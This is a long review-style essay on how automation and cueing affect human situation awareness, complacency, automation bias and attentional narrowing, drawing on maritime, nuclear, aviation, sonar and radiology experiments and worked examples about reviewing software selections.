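Operators can lose situation awareness before anything fails. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, 2023), 16 students took a 75-metre trading ship through a simulation of the Isefjord in Denmark. Each student steered one route with a joystick and let an autopilot steer the other. The simulator froze three times on each route for SAGAT questions. Half the students also had to respond to frequent sound signals, some of which required extra tasks such as remembering a four-digit number.

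Autopilot navigation lowered the total awareness score, mostly because students did worse on projection. They were less able to give the distance to the next waypoint or say how the ship would change course there. Perception and comprehension did not fall significantly overall. Extra tasks also lowered awareness, and the two effects were additive. The autopilot did not free enough attention to offset them.

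Unlike someone steering by hand, a person using an autopilot doesn't need to know about the next turn until the autopilot fails, so some of the lost projection may be reasonable. It is harder to justify that students on autopilot were worse at saying how many vessels were close by, even though a tablet showed these as bright red icons. The students described buildings on the shore slightly better than when they steered, so they weren't simply looking around less. With so few students and several separate tests, the vessel result could still be due to chance. The autopilot never failed, so the experiment doesn't show whether poorer projection would have slowed recovery.

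### What 18 experiments have in common

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Effect sizes were reported for few of them, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result. They gave two conditions the same rank if the difference between their results was not statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

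| Result as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally meant better routine performance and less work, but also poorer awareness and worse performance after the automation failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The team found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without these drawbacks, so it rejected the advice that medium levels are best.

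The workload and awareness figures are the weakest. The workload result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the awareness result just passed it. The awareness measure also counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness, which comes close to the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised in 2004. Tau measures how consistently results follow the degree of automation, not how much they change, so delays of half a second and half a minute could produce the same value.

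The team's most influential finding is that the losses become marked when automation that analyses information also chooses or recommends an action. In six experiments that compared automation with and without this added role, the tau for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the tau for return-to-manual performance fell to −0.90. Designers have often read this as a boundary they should hesitate to cross. But only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance after a complete breakdown, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, another member of the team, worked on both. In the 2019 submarine experiment, the automation crossed the same boundary without a comparable loss. In the 2025 air traffic experiment, recovery was slower but accuracy did not drop significantly. The boundary seems a reasonable warning, but −0.90 is much too precise a guide to what will happen in another system.

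### Does the trade-off appear in real control rooms?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent years studying nuclear control rooms, doubt that results from students carry over to experienced crews. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they note that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and they see little sign of the trade-off in those four. However, only one of the four, a 2005 study of air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance. It found no effect, which is weak evidence against the trade-off.

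Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence comes from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, using a computerised procedure system set to several degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and neither workload nor performance during failures changed as the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the model to complex work.

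Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment did not test their claim. A valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working, and a working aid should help a crew deal with a faulty valve. The awareness questionnaire asked which plant measurements were important, which a well-trained operator might know without knowing whether a valve was open. The study did not measure routine performance and perhaps had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased.

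The objections about the valve and the questionnaire are strong. The 2019 study gives good reason to think that more automation can help a crew handle a plant fault, but it offers little evidence about a crew whose automation has misled them. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that null results are still informative and that they suspect the effects are trivially small outside the laboratory. In 2024 they also argued for broadening the idea of automation failure to include software that works as designed on bad sensor data. This matters for selection because, if an underwater microphone stops picking up sound from one bearing, the tracker may work flawlessly and still omit every vessel there.

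Jamieson and Skraaning's other nuclear studies make the evidence more mixed. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. They searched the records for moments when operators had lost touch with the process and identified 17 probable cases, but found none of the drop in performance they had expected. A 2002 experiment found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. Its participants worked alone, were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, and did not have to use the procedure system.

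The same talk raises the problem of how to classify levels of automation before measuring anything. Experts had classified six scenarios from a 1998 experiment as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by counting the automatic devices involved and adding up how long they ran, but they could get almost any classification depending on the formula. Airlines had similar trouble, according to a 2013 report they quote. Several began with strict levels of automation for their pilots but dropped them because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale.

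David Kaber, Endsley's partner in the 1999 experiment, accepts many of these complaints but would keep and repair the framework. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he concedes that experiments on levels of automation have given inconsistent results, but thinks the levels are useful to designers and should stay until something better exists. In his slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he calls for descriptions of how people respond to different levels, which researchers could use to build more detailed frameworks. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, likewise argued that the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified some parts and elaborated others. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help after 65 years of poor predictions, and they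 don't accept that critics must supply a replacement before anyone abandons a faulty theory.

The critics are right that a label such as "level 3" is very little help in choosing a tool. The designer should write down, for each task, what the software does and what the person still has to do. But the nuclear experiments don't show that professionals notice when automation is wrong, and the 2021 submarine experiment gives some reason to worry that they won't.

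### Automating information or the decision

The argument for automating only the information stage is that the operator still has to think about each contact. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) tested 12 professional pilots on a simulated mission in which a computer found and identified the target, and either the computer or the pilot then released the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the release decision. Under both arrangements, they tracked a course with less error than when they did the targeting by hand. The study recommends leaving weapon release to pilots solely because of these performance results. It does not show that pilots would have caught a wrongly identified target, which would be a more important reason to leave the decision to them.

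In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues asked people to choose uncrewed vehicles for missions. Participants decided faster and more accurately when the software recommended a vehicle. Without a recommendation, they seemed to study the additional information more closely, but it did not improve their decisions. More information therefore cannot always replace a recommendation, particularly when an operator has hundreds of contacts to review.

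The better choice can depend on how often the software is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose operators handle 2,000 contacts and the software has the right answer for 1,900. If the software only organises the information, operators make mistakes on 5% of those 1,900 contacts and on 30% of the 100 that the software gets wrong. If it makes recommendations, the rates are 2% and 60%. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern of the lumberjack effect.

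| | Mistakes where the software is right | Mistakes where it is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 95 | 30 | 125 |
| Recommendations | 38 | 60 | 98 |

Recommendations are the better choice here, and would remain so until the software was wrong about roughly one contact in eleven. Suppose, though, that the contacts it gets wrong include most of the dangerous ones, so a mistake on those contacts counts ten times as much. The weighted totals become 395 for information only and 638 for recommendations. Recommendations would then be better only if the software was wrong on fewer than about 1% of contacts. A team can estimate all four rates in a trial with its own operators, provided that the trial includes some software errors the operators aren't warned about.

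How much to automate also depends on the time available for recovery. Twelve seconds may be critical when two aircraft are converging, but a lawyer who discovers that a document classifier has failed can usually stop and rerun it. A slow return to manual work is therefore a poor reason to reject automated decisions in document review. The decision should depend instead on whether anyone will discover a failure before the documents go out.

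Automating only the information can be less cautious than it sounds. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' study could recover from a missed highlight because the aircraft were still on the map. If the software had removed every aircraft it did not highlight, the students would still have formally decided about each conflict, but they could not have seen the six that it missed. A team that wants operators to keep the decision should let the software sort, join up and mark contacts, but keep the unselected ones accessible to operators. If there are too many to keep accessible, the team is automating decisions about the unselected contacts and should judge the filter by how many relevant ones it omits.

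## Anticipating when reviewers will stop checking

Keeping unselected contacts on the display helps only if someone looks at them. An officer who searches the raw display every few minutes in the first week may hardly glance at it by the third month, and the daily results won't show the change while the tracker works well. Researchers who studied people monitoring automation called this complacency. Those who studied people receiving a computer's advice wrote about automation bias, and the two groups worked mostly separately for years. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both sets of experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed one model to explain them.

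### How attention drifts away

The model starts with a person who has other things to do. Suppose an officer must answer the radio, keep the log and compare the tracker's symbols with the raw sonar. Radio calls need a reply and the tracker doesn't, so on a busy watch the officer skips the comparison. How readily this happens depends on the automation (how reliable and steady it is, and how much it does), the other work, and the officer, including their attitude to technology and how tired they are.

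The tracker is usually right, so skipping the comparison usually has no consequences. The officer comes to see skipping as safe, and each uneventful watch strengthens the habit. When the tracker then drops a vessel or mislabels one, the officer misses the vessel (an omission error) or acts on the wrong label (a commission error). Discovering a failure reduces the officer's trust and brings the checking back, but a good tracker fails so rarely that this correction may come very late.

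Complacency and automation bias overlap in the model because both involve giving too little attention to evidence other than the machine's output. This inattention doesn't require laziness. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of an operator as a network that learns from experience. The simulation reproduced several experimental findings, including the basic complacency effect and the influence of varying reliability.

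People can also miss things they look at directly. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla the size of a matchbook into the scan, and 83% of the radiologists did not report it, though many of them had looked directly at it. The experiment involved no automation, so it shows only that a narrow task can have this effect. But confirming or rejecting a machine's selections is also a narrow task, and a reviewer may open the right file, look at the right line and still not notice that it contradicts the machine.

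### Steady automation and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known study of complacency. In a flight simulation on a personal computer, participants kept a target centred by hand, managed fuel, and supervised an automated routine that detected and dealt with system malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Forty people took part across two experiments, each for four half-hour sessions.

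After about 20 minutes, people with steady automation were catching roughly a third of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while people with variable automation were catching about 82%. The steady group included people whose routine missed almost half of all malfunctions, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. Changes in reliability may have kept reminding people that the routine needed watching. Reliability does seem to matter as well. In another 1993 experiment, May and colleagues found that people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people monitoring without it.

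When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was steady. This supports the idea that competing work draws attention away. But malfunctions came more than once a minute in the simulation, so participants always had something to look out for. The result therefore doesn't show that a team could prevent complacency by giving someone nothing to do but check.

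In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) asked airline pilots to monitor a simulated flight. According to UC Santa Barbara's account of the study, the pilots missed 25% of the altitude crossings they were supposed to watch for. Interruptions caused some of the misses, but when nobody interrupted the pilots, their minds wandered, in some cases up to half the times the researchers asked what they were thinking about. A reviewer with no competing tasks can therefore still miss items out of boredom.

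### When the aid is silent and when it is wrong

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who worked with NASA in the 1990s, wanted to know whether people miss events because of an aid or would have missed them anyway. Skitka describes a direct test in *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a moving circle with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

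The session contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka warned students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who checked could get every answer right.

| Result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
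| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid made students more accurate overall but much worse at noticing events it did not announce, and total accuracy alone would not show that loss.

Students failed to check the aid even though they did not think it was infallible, which complicates the usual account of complacency. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when the real figure was 94%. The aid also did not improve their tracking or reduce the difficulty they reported, so there is no sign that they made good use of the attention they saved. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. Asking reviewers whose job they think it is to find what a tool misses may therefore be more informative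 than asking how accurate they think the tool is.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two kinds of failure in a simulation in which people diagnosed faults in an environmental control process. An automated aid gave perfect advice for several trials, then without warning gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout. Missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. They link the effect of missing advice to complacency and that of wrong advice to automation bias, and conclude that wrong advice is the more troublesome failure.

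Omitted items are not necessarily the lesser problem with a selection tool, because they leave no sign that anything is missing. By contrast, a person who expects a diagnosis and receives none can see that it is missing and start working it out. Skitka's unannounced events are more like omitted items, because nothing prompted the students to look. A 2024 experiment by Matzen and colleagues also found that people had more trouble detecting an AI system's missed targets than its false alarms. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) includes the experiment in its review of 35 studies.

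### Conditions that predict less checking

Competing work is the best-supported predictor that reviewers will stop checking, because removing it made the complacency in the 1993 experiment disappear. But busy people do not always stop checking. In a 2020 experiment by Sato and colleagues with an alarm that was only 70% reliable, people under high load still divided their attention well enough to keep monitoring the system. People who believed the risks were high also trusted the alarm more, particularly under high load, so high stakes alone are a poor guarantee that people will check.

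People check a system less when it is consistently reliable, and the effect may grow with experience. Bailey and Scerbo concluded in 2007 that long experience and complex tasks can severely impair people's ability to monitor highly reliable systems for unexpected states, and they found that people with higher trust monitored less well. In a 2022 study by Nourani and colleagues, users who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. A pilot project that starts with easy documents may therefore lead reviewers to rely on the system too much. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that people also carry trust over from one AI system to the next, so reviewers may start with habits they formed on a different tool.

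Rare failures are harder to study, because an experiment with only one failure yields one observation per person. The result of the 2015 fault-diagnosis experiment is therefore valuable, because it shows how people responded to the first failure after a run of perfect advice. Most other experiments include far more errors than a good tool would make. For example, a 2018 study of 30 doctors by Bond and colleagues used automated readings of heart tracings that were wrong half the time. If people follow wrong advice when it is that common, they may well do so more often when it is rare, but this kind of experiment can't measure how much more often.

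Time pressure makes people rely more on an AI system's suggestions. Cao and colleagues (2023) varied how long people could study a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion and how long they had to decide afterwards. People stayed closer to the suggestion when they had less time to decide, and trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to study the problem first. The effect was weaker in tasks that required more reasoning, such as spatial puzzles. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) also found that extra time helped people move away from a wrong suggestion.

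People also check less when checking is hard work. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people are more likely to trust automation too much when confirming its output is complicated. A lawyer can check a document classifier's label by reading one page. Checking a language model's summary of 40 documents may mean reading all 40, in which case the summary saves no time. In a 2023 study of software for choosing job applicants, Kupfer and colleagues found that people who checked recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Highly condensed charts led people to check less but did not make their decisions worse. Less checking is therefore a warning sign, but a team still has to measure whether it makes decisions worse.

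### Experts, practice and instructions

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and judged that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects experts, that it occurs in teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared people working alone with pairs who shared responsibility for watching the instruments. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events the aid didn't announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Participants who had learned about automation bias and the errors it leads to made fewer commission errors than the others, but no fewer omission errors. An instruction to verify the aid's output gives people something to do when the aid issues a prompt, but when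 it issues none, they have no cue to check.

The evidence on expertise shows a similar difference. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. More experienced readers were less likely to accept a wrongly raised risk category, but readers at all three experience levels made similar numbers of omission errors. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. That seems true of wrong suggestions, though experts are still not safe from them. There is much less reason to expect experience to protect a reviewer from what the machine leaves out.

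Telling people that they are responsible has also had little effect. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make airline pilots feel accountable for their performance in a simulator, with no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Kupfer and colleagues found that telling people about the errors the system might make led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility did not.

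### When does a missed error show complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that most of these experiments measured missed failures rather than complacency. Even a perfect monitor misses some failures. Suppose an operator has several instruments to watch, and the best possible schedule allows a glance at one gauge every 30 seconds. If a failure shows on that gauge for only ten seconds, an operator following the schedule will, on average, miss it two times out of three without doing anything wrong. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often an ideal monitor would look and then show that the operator looked less often. Without that comparison, Moray and Inagaki write in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the design may be at fault.

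The same reasoning applies to a reviewer deciding whether to check a machine's decision. Let *p* be the chance that the decision is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *H* the harm from an undetected error and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*

If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors, and an undetected error wastes 50 hours of work, then each check saves 24 minutes on average, so a reviewer who skips a six-minute check is complacent. If the machine is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the check saves 2.4 minutes, and the same reviewer is right to skip it. An observer who doesn't know the error rate can't tell the two cases apart. The reviewer may not know it either, which is a reason to keep checking a sample even when checking every item isn't worthwhile.

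*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, assigns a penalty to departures from it, and applies the result to previously published data. In the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. If growing complacency had caused their poor detection, their efficiency should have fallen. The result depends on how the model sets its penalties, but it shows that a poor detection rate and a decline in checking are separate findings.

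In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured checking more directly, by recording what people looked at before they accepted advice. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants could test a diagnosis by opening the relevant system readings, and the computer logged each one they opened. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could score how complete the check was. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least, though some who checked too little still avoided the error. Practice with occasional failures of the aid led people to check more.

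The logs also show which people never opened the evidence and which opened it but still made an error. In a 2012 paper on the same kind of task, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch concluded that people commit errors in three ways: they check incompletely, they see contradictory readings and discount them, or they look at the readings without taking them in. Each needs a different remedy. Making evidence easier to open may help someone who hasn't opened it, but it won't help someone who has read it and trusts the machine more.

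These studies answer only part of the objection. Complete checking means opening every necessary reading, which may not be the best use of someone's time. If the aid is nearly always right and other work is urgent, even an ideal monitor might leave some readings closed. A log is still much better evidence than an interview afterwards, because people can misremember what they saw. The pilots in the 1998 experiment sometimes "remembered" cues that they had expected but that had not been there.

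### People checking modern AI output

Romeo and Conti's review covers experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. In most of the studies, people made decisions with a recommendation from an AI system, and the most common measure of automation bias was how often they agreed when the recommendation was wrong. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to this measure, because agreement may mean that people didn't check, or that they checked a difficult case and reached the same wrong conclusion. The review also leaves out preprints and conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, and it treats complacency and automation bias as interchangeable. It is a good guide to whether people still follow wrong advice, but it is less useful for explaining why they do.

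The experiments from 2025 suggest that better technology has not solved the problem. Kim and colleagues found that false alarms from an AI system affected radiologists' diagnoses of brain aneurysms, although the most experienced readers remained the most accurate and consistent. In dermatology, Küper and colleagues found that trust explained up to 24% of the variation in how far people relied on AI advice, whether or not that reliance was warranted. Tatasciore and Loft, who also worked on the submarine experiments, gave people feedback meant to match their trust to the aid's actual accuracy, but it did not help them detect wrong recommendations.

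Romeo and Conti report that explanations often make people more willing to accept a system without making their decisions more accurate. Very simple explanations can encourage unearned trust, and complicated ones add to the work of checking. In a 2021 study, people preferred and trusted the versions of a system that demanded less thought, even though they followed wrong advice more often when using them. A team that relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore choose the design that makes its reviewers least careful.

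*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias, a distinction that fits the logging studies well. In the weak form, people follow a system's signal, or the absence of one, without consulting evidence they could easily have consulted. In the strong form, they follow the system despite knowing about evidence against it. The weak form resembles complacency, and the paper plausibly associates it with negligence. But a reviewer who has only an afternoon for a search of the unselected documents that would take three days hasn't neglected readily accessible evidence.

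Narrow instructions can also lead a model to omit important findings before the reviewer sees anything. Shin gave four AI models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated finding that could kill the patient. The models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for every significant finding, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The two worst performers, GPT-4o and its smaller version, date from 2024. The newer models did considerably better but were still not safe.

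A doctor who asked about the nodule and carefully checked what the answer said about it could find nothing wrong. Shin predicts that a model's omissions and a doctor's complacency will compound each other. The experiment included no doctors, so it did not test this, but the prediction follows naturally from what human reviewers did when Skitka's aid gave no alert.

### Reviewers who override correct output

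Some reviewers instead distrust the machine and reject correct output, which in the review of selected items means discarding relevant ones. According to Romeo and Conti, a first failure is especially damaging to trust, and experts are particularly likely to stick with their own judgement. In Küper and colleagues' 2025 study, people overall relied too little on the advice, and those with more medical experience relied more on themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew a lot struck the best balance.

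Reviewers' stated distrust of automated advice is a poor guide to whether they will follow it. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from AI lower than advice labelled as human, but still followed it. People may also trust a computer selectively, following it more readily when it agrees with a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants to decide whether to end teachers' contracts, using a computer's scores. Participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the name was Dutch.

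A team can't detect any of this from how often reviewers agree with the machine. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 relevance decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 50 of the 1,000:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overridden, of 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Correct decisions overridden, of 950 | 10 | 45 |
| Mistakes remaining | 20 | 90 |

Reviewers A and B both agree with the machine 95% of the time, but A removes more than half of its mistakes, while B leaves the results worse than no review would. Reviewer B relies on the machine too much where it is wrong and too little where it is right, so a general instruction to trust it more or less would not help. To tell them apart, a team needs items with known answers, including some that the machine got wrong, and separate scores for accepting its errors and for rejecting its correct decisions.

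## Choosing how selected and unselected items are displayed

Even a reviewer who means to check every contact can overlook an unmarked one because of how the screen presents it. A bright box around one contact draws people's eyes there first and helps them find it faster, but they may stop looking once they have dealt with it, before checking the others. Many researchers call this attentional narrowing "attentional tunnelling".

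### What a mark does to search time

The simplest model of visual search assumes that people inspect items one at a time and stop when they find the target. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a dissertation on searching with head-mounted displays, sets out the model, which dates from 1964. Let *N* be the number of items on the display, *t* the time it takes to inspect one item and move on, and *a* the time it takes to make and confirm a response. On average, a person finds a target after inspecting half the items, but has to inspect every item to conclude that there is no target. A perfect cue leaves one item to inspect. For a display with 40 contacts, with invented values of 0.25 seconds for *t* and 0.5 seconds for *a*, the model gives these times:

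| Situation | Formula | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Target present, no mark | *a* + *tN*/2 | 5.5 seconds |
| Target absent, no mark | *a* + *tN* | 10.5 seconds |
| Perfect mark on the target | *a* + *t* | 0.75 seconds |

The mark saves almost five seconds, but only if the officer is looking for one contact and can stop after finding it. An officer who must find every vessel that matters has to inspect all 40 contacts, which takes 10.5 seconds whether or not the software marks one, because the other 39 still need to be inspected. By this estimate, a mark makes the whole search faster only if the officer leaves part of the display unsearched. A buyer who hears that a tool halves search time should ask whether operators still inspected the unmarked items.

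The model is crude, because some targets stand out immediately no matter how many other items surround them, and people's expectations guide where they look first. Warden still considers it a reasonable approximation that many experiments have confirmed.

Real searchers also differ from the model in that they don't inspect each item exactly once. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, note that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked, and that checking every item methodically is difficult or impossible in most circumstances. A 2017 study, *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, found that simple feedback showing people where they had looked didn't help. Since searchers can't tell when they have checked everything, they need some other reason to stop, and dealing with the last marked item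 is a convenient one.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a search can end early. A person may stop after finding one target (radiologists call this satisfaction of search) or assume that the software has already marked every target. People also give up sooner when targets are rare, as they are in most screening. Moher and colleagues attribute early quitting to the relevance of the cue. If they are right, a mark that usually points to something worth finding would be more likely to end a search than a meaningless flash.

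A mark can also affect how people judge an item they have found. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a 2023 study of searches for cancer in mammograms, distinguishes finding a mass from deciding what it is. In one of its experiments, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software's mark was wrong. Similar experiments from the same laboratory have not always found this. But if the effect is real, making unmarked items easier to see will solve only part of the problem, because a reviewer may take the missing mark as evidence that an item is harmless.

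### Where marking helps

Cues can improve performance a great deal. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues*, Hancock, Mercado and colleagues (2013) tested 60 cadets at the United States Military Academy. The cadets watched three screens at once, which showed text messages, the view from a moving vehicle, and a map of friendly and hostile forces. They clicked a button when a message came from a particular sender, a specified route marker appeared, or a symbol dropped onto the map. In some sessions, a belt vibrated on the side of the relevant screen, a speaker beneath that screen sounded, or both happened. Each session lasted about five minutes and contained 15 targets.

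| Average per session | No cue | Touch | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time (seconds) | 3.41 | 1.94 | 2.12 | 1.93 |
| Missed targets | 2.33 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| False alarms | 3.00 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Workload score | 35.6 | 24.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |

All three kinds of cue made responses faster and the work less demanding. Sound reduced errors significantly, with or without touch, while touch alone did not. The cadets preferred having both. The cues indicated only which screen the target was on, so the cadets still had to find it there and had little reason to fix on one spot. But every target had a cue and every cue was correct, so the experiment measured the benefit of perfect cues, not how cueing some targets affects responses to those without a cue.

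In Warden's three experiments, cues also made searches more efficient on a wide desktop display, with an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the user's view, and in a moving virtual-reality scene. Results for marks on medical scans are more mixed. *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2015) reports an eye-tracking study of doctors looking for growths in colon scans with and without marks. With marks, the doctors looked at the growths sooner but spent longer on the scans. Finding the marked item faster therefore doesn't necessarily make the review faster, and readers who slow down may be doing so to look elsewhere.

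The benefit can disappear when trained operators do their own job. Smith and colleagues studied active-duty personnel who search sonar images of the seabed for threats. In each session, participants scrolled through a long scan containing five objects of the main target type and five of two other types. The software drew dashed circles around possible objects of the main type, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. Like the tools already in use, it missed some objects and circled some harmless ones.

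The 36 participants whose results counted did four sessions while staying awake for about 24 hours. They worked without circles in one of the first two sessions, when they were alert, and with circles in the other three. While alert, they found 79.4% of the main objects with the circles and 78.7% without. False alarms hardly differed either. Participants took about 14 minutes longer with the circles, but the statistical evidence for a real delay was weak.

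With the circles, participants found about as many objects at seven the next morning as they had while alert. Nobody worked without circles while tired, so this result doesn't establish that the software protected them from fatigue. Smith and colleagues had previously found that trained operators also kept up their performance through a similar night without the software, and they think expertise and practice are the more likely explanation. When tired, participants were more confident about their false alarms, and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. They also trusted the software less, but still accepted and rejected its circles at much the same rates.

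The detection scores covered only the main type of object, which was the only type the software looked for. They can't show whether the circles drew attention away from the other two types, which a navy worried about attentional narrowing would want to know.

### Unmarked and unexpected targets

Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull reported in 1999 that marking targets with cues helped people find the ones they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Yeh and Wickens found the same pattern in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000). In that study, 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets, some of them cued, in simulated terrain while also doing a terrain association task. Half steered through the terrain, and the other half watched a recording of someone else's route. Neither steering nor more realistic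 scenery directly changed how much people trusted the display. Later researchers usually cite Yeh and Wickens's 2001 journal article for this narrowing of attention.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the effect depends on the details of the test. In the doctoral thesis *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) tested it three times with a video game in which players watched a scene and clicked on threats. The game marked the common threats in some conditions but never marked a rare threat, so Nicoll measured the harm from marking by the share of players who missed the rare threat.

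In the first experiment, each player met the rare threat many times, both with and without marks on the common ones. The marks improved performance on the common threats. They were also predicted to worsen detection of rare threats, but the results showed only a general trend in that direction, even though players gave the marked characters much more attention. In the second experiment, each player saw one rare threat and worked under only one condition. Players with marks missed the rare threat more often, even when the marks carried no useful information. The third experiment repeated the second in virtual reality. Players with useful marks again missed the rare threat more often, but useless marks made little difference.

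The change of design between the first two experiments is a likely explanation, because someone who has already met three unmarked threats knows to look for a fourth. Other features changed at the same time, so this isn't certain. If it is right, a team that tests its display by repeatedly inserting unmarked targets will underestimate the harm, and should give special weight to each operator's first encounter with one. It might also help to let unmarked relevant items appear often enough that operators keep expecting them, which is simple to do.

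Warden's results are less clear-cut. In all three of her experiments, people searched for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a less expected but more important target, which never was. She found only a trend towards missing the important target when cues were present, but stronger evidence that people followed wrong cues. Together, the experiments suggest that attentional narrowing is a real risk, but its size varies too much to apply a figure from one display to another.

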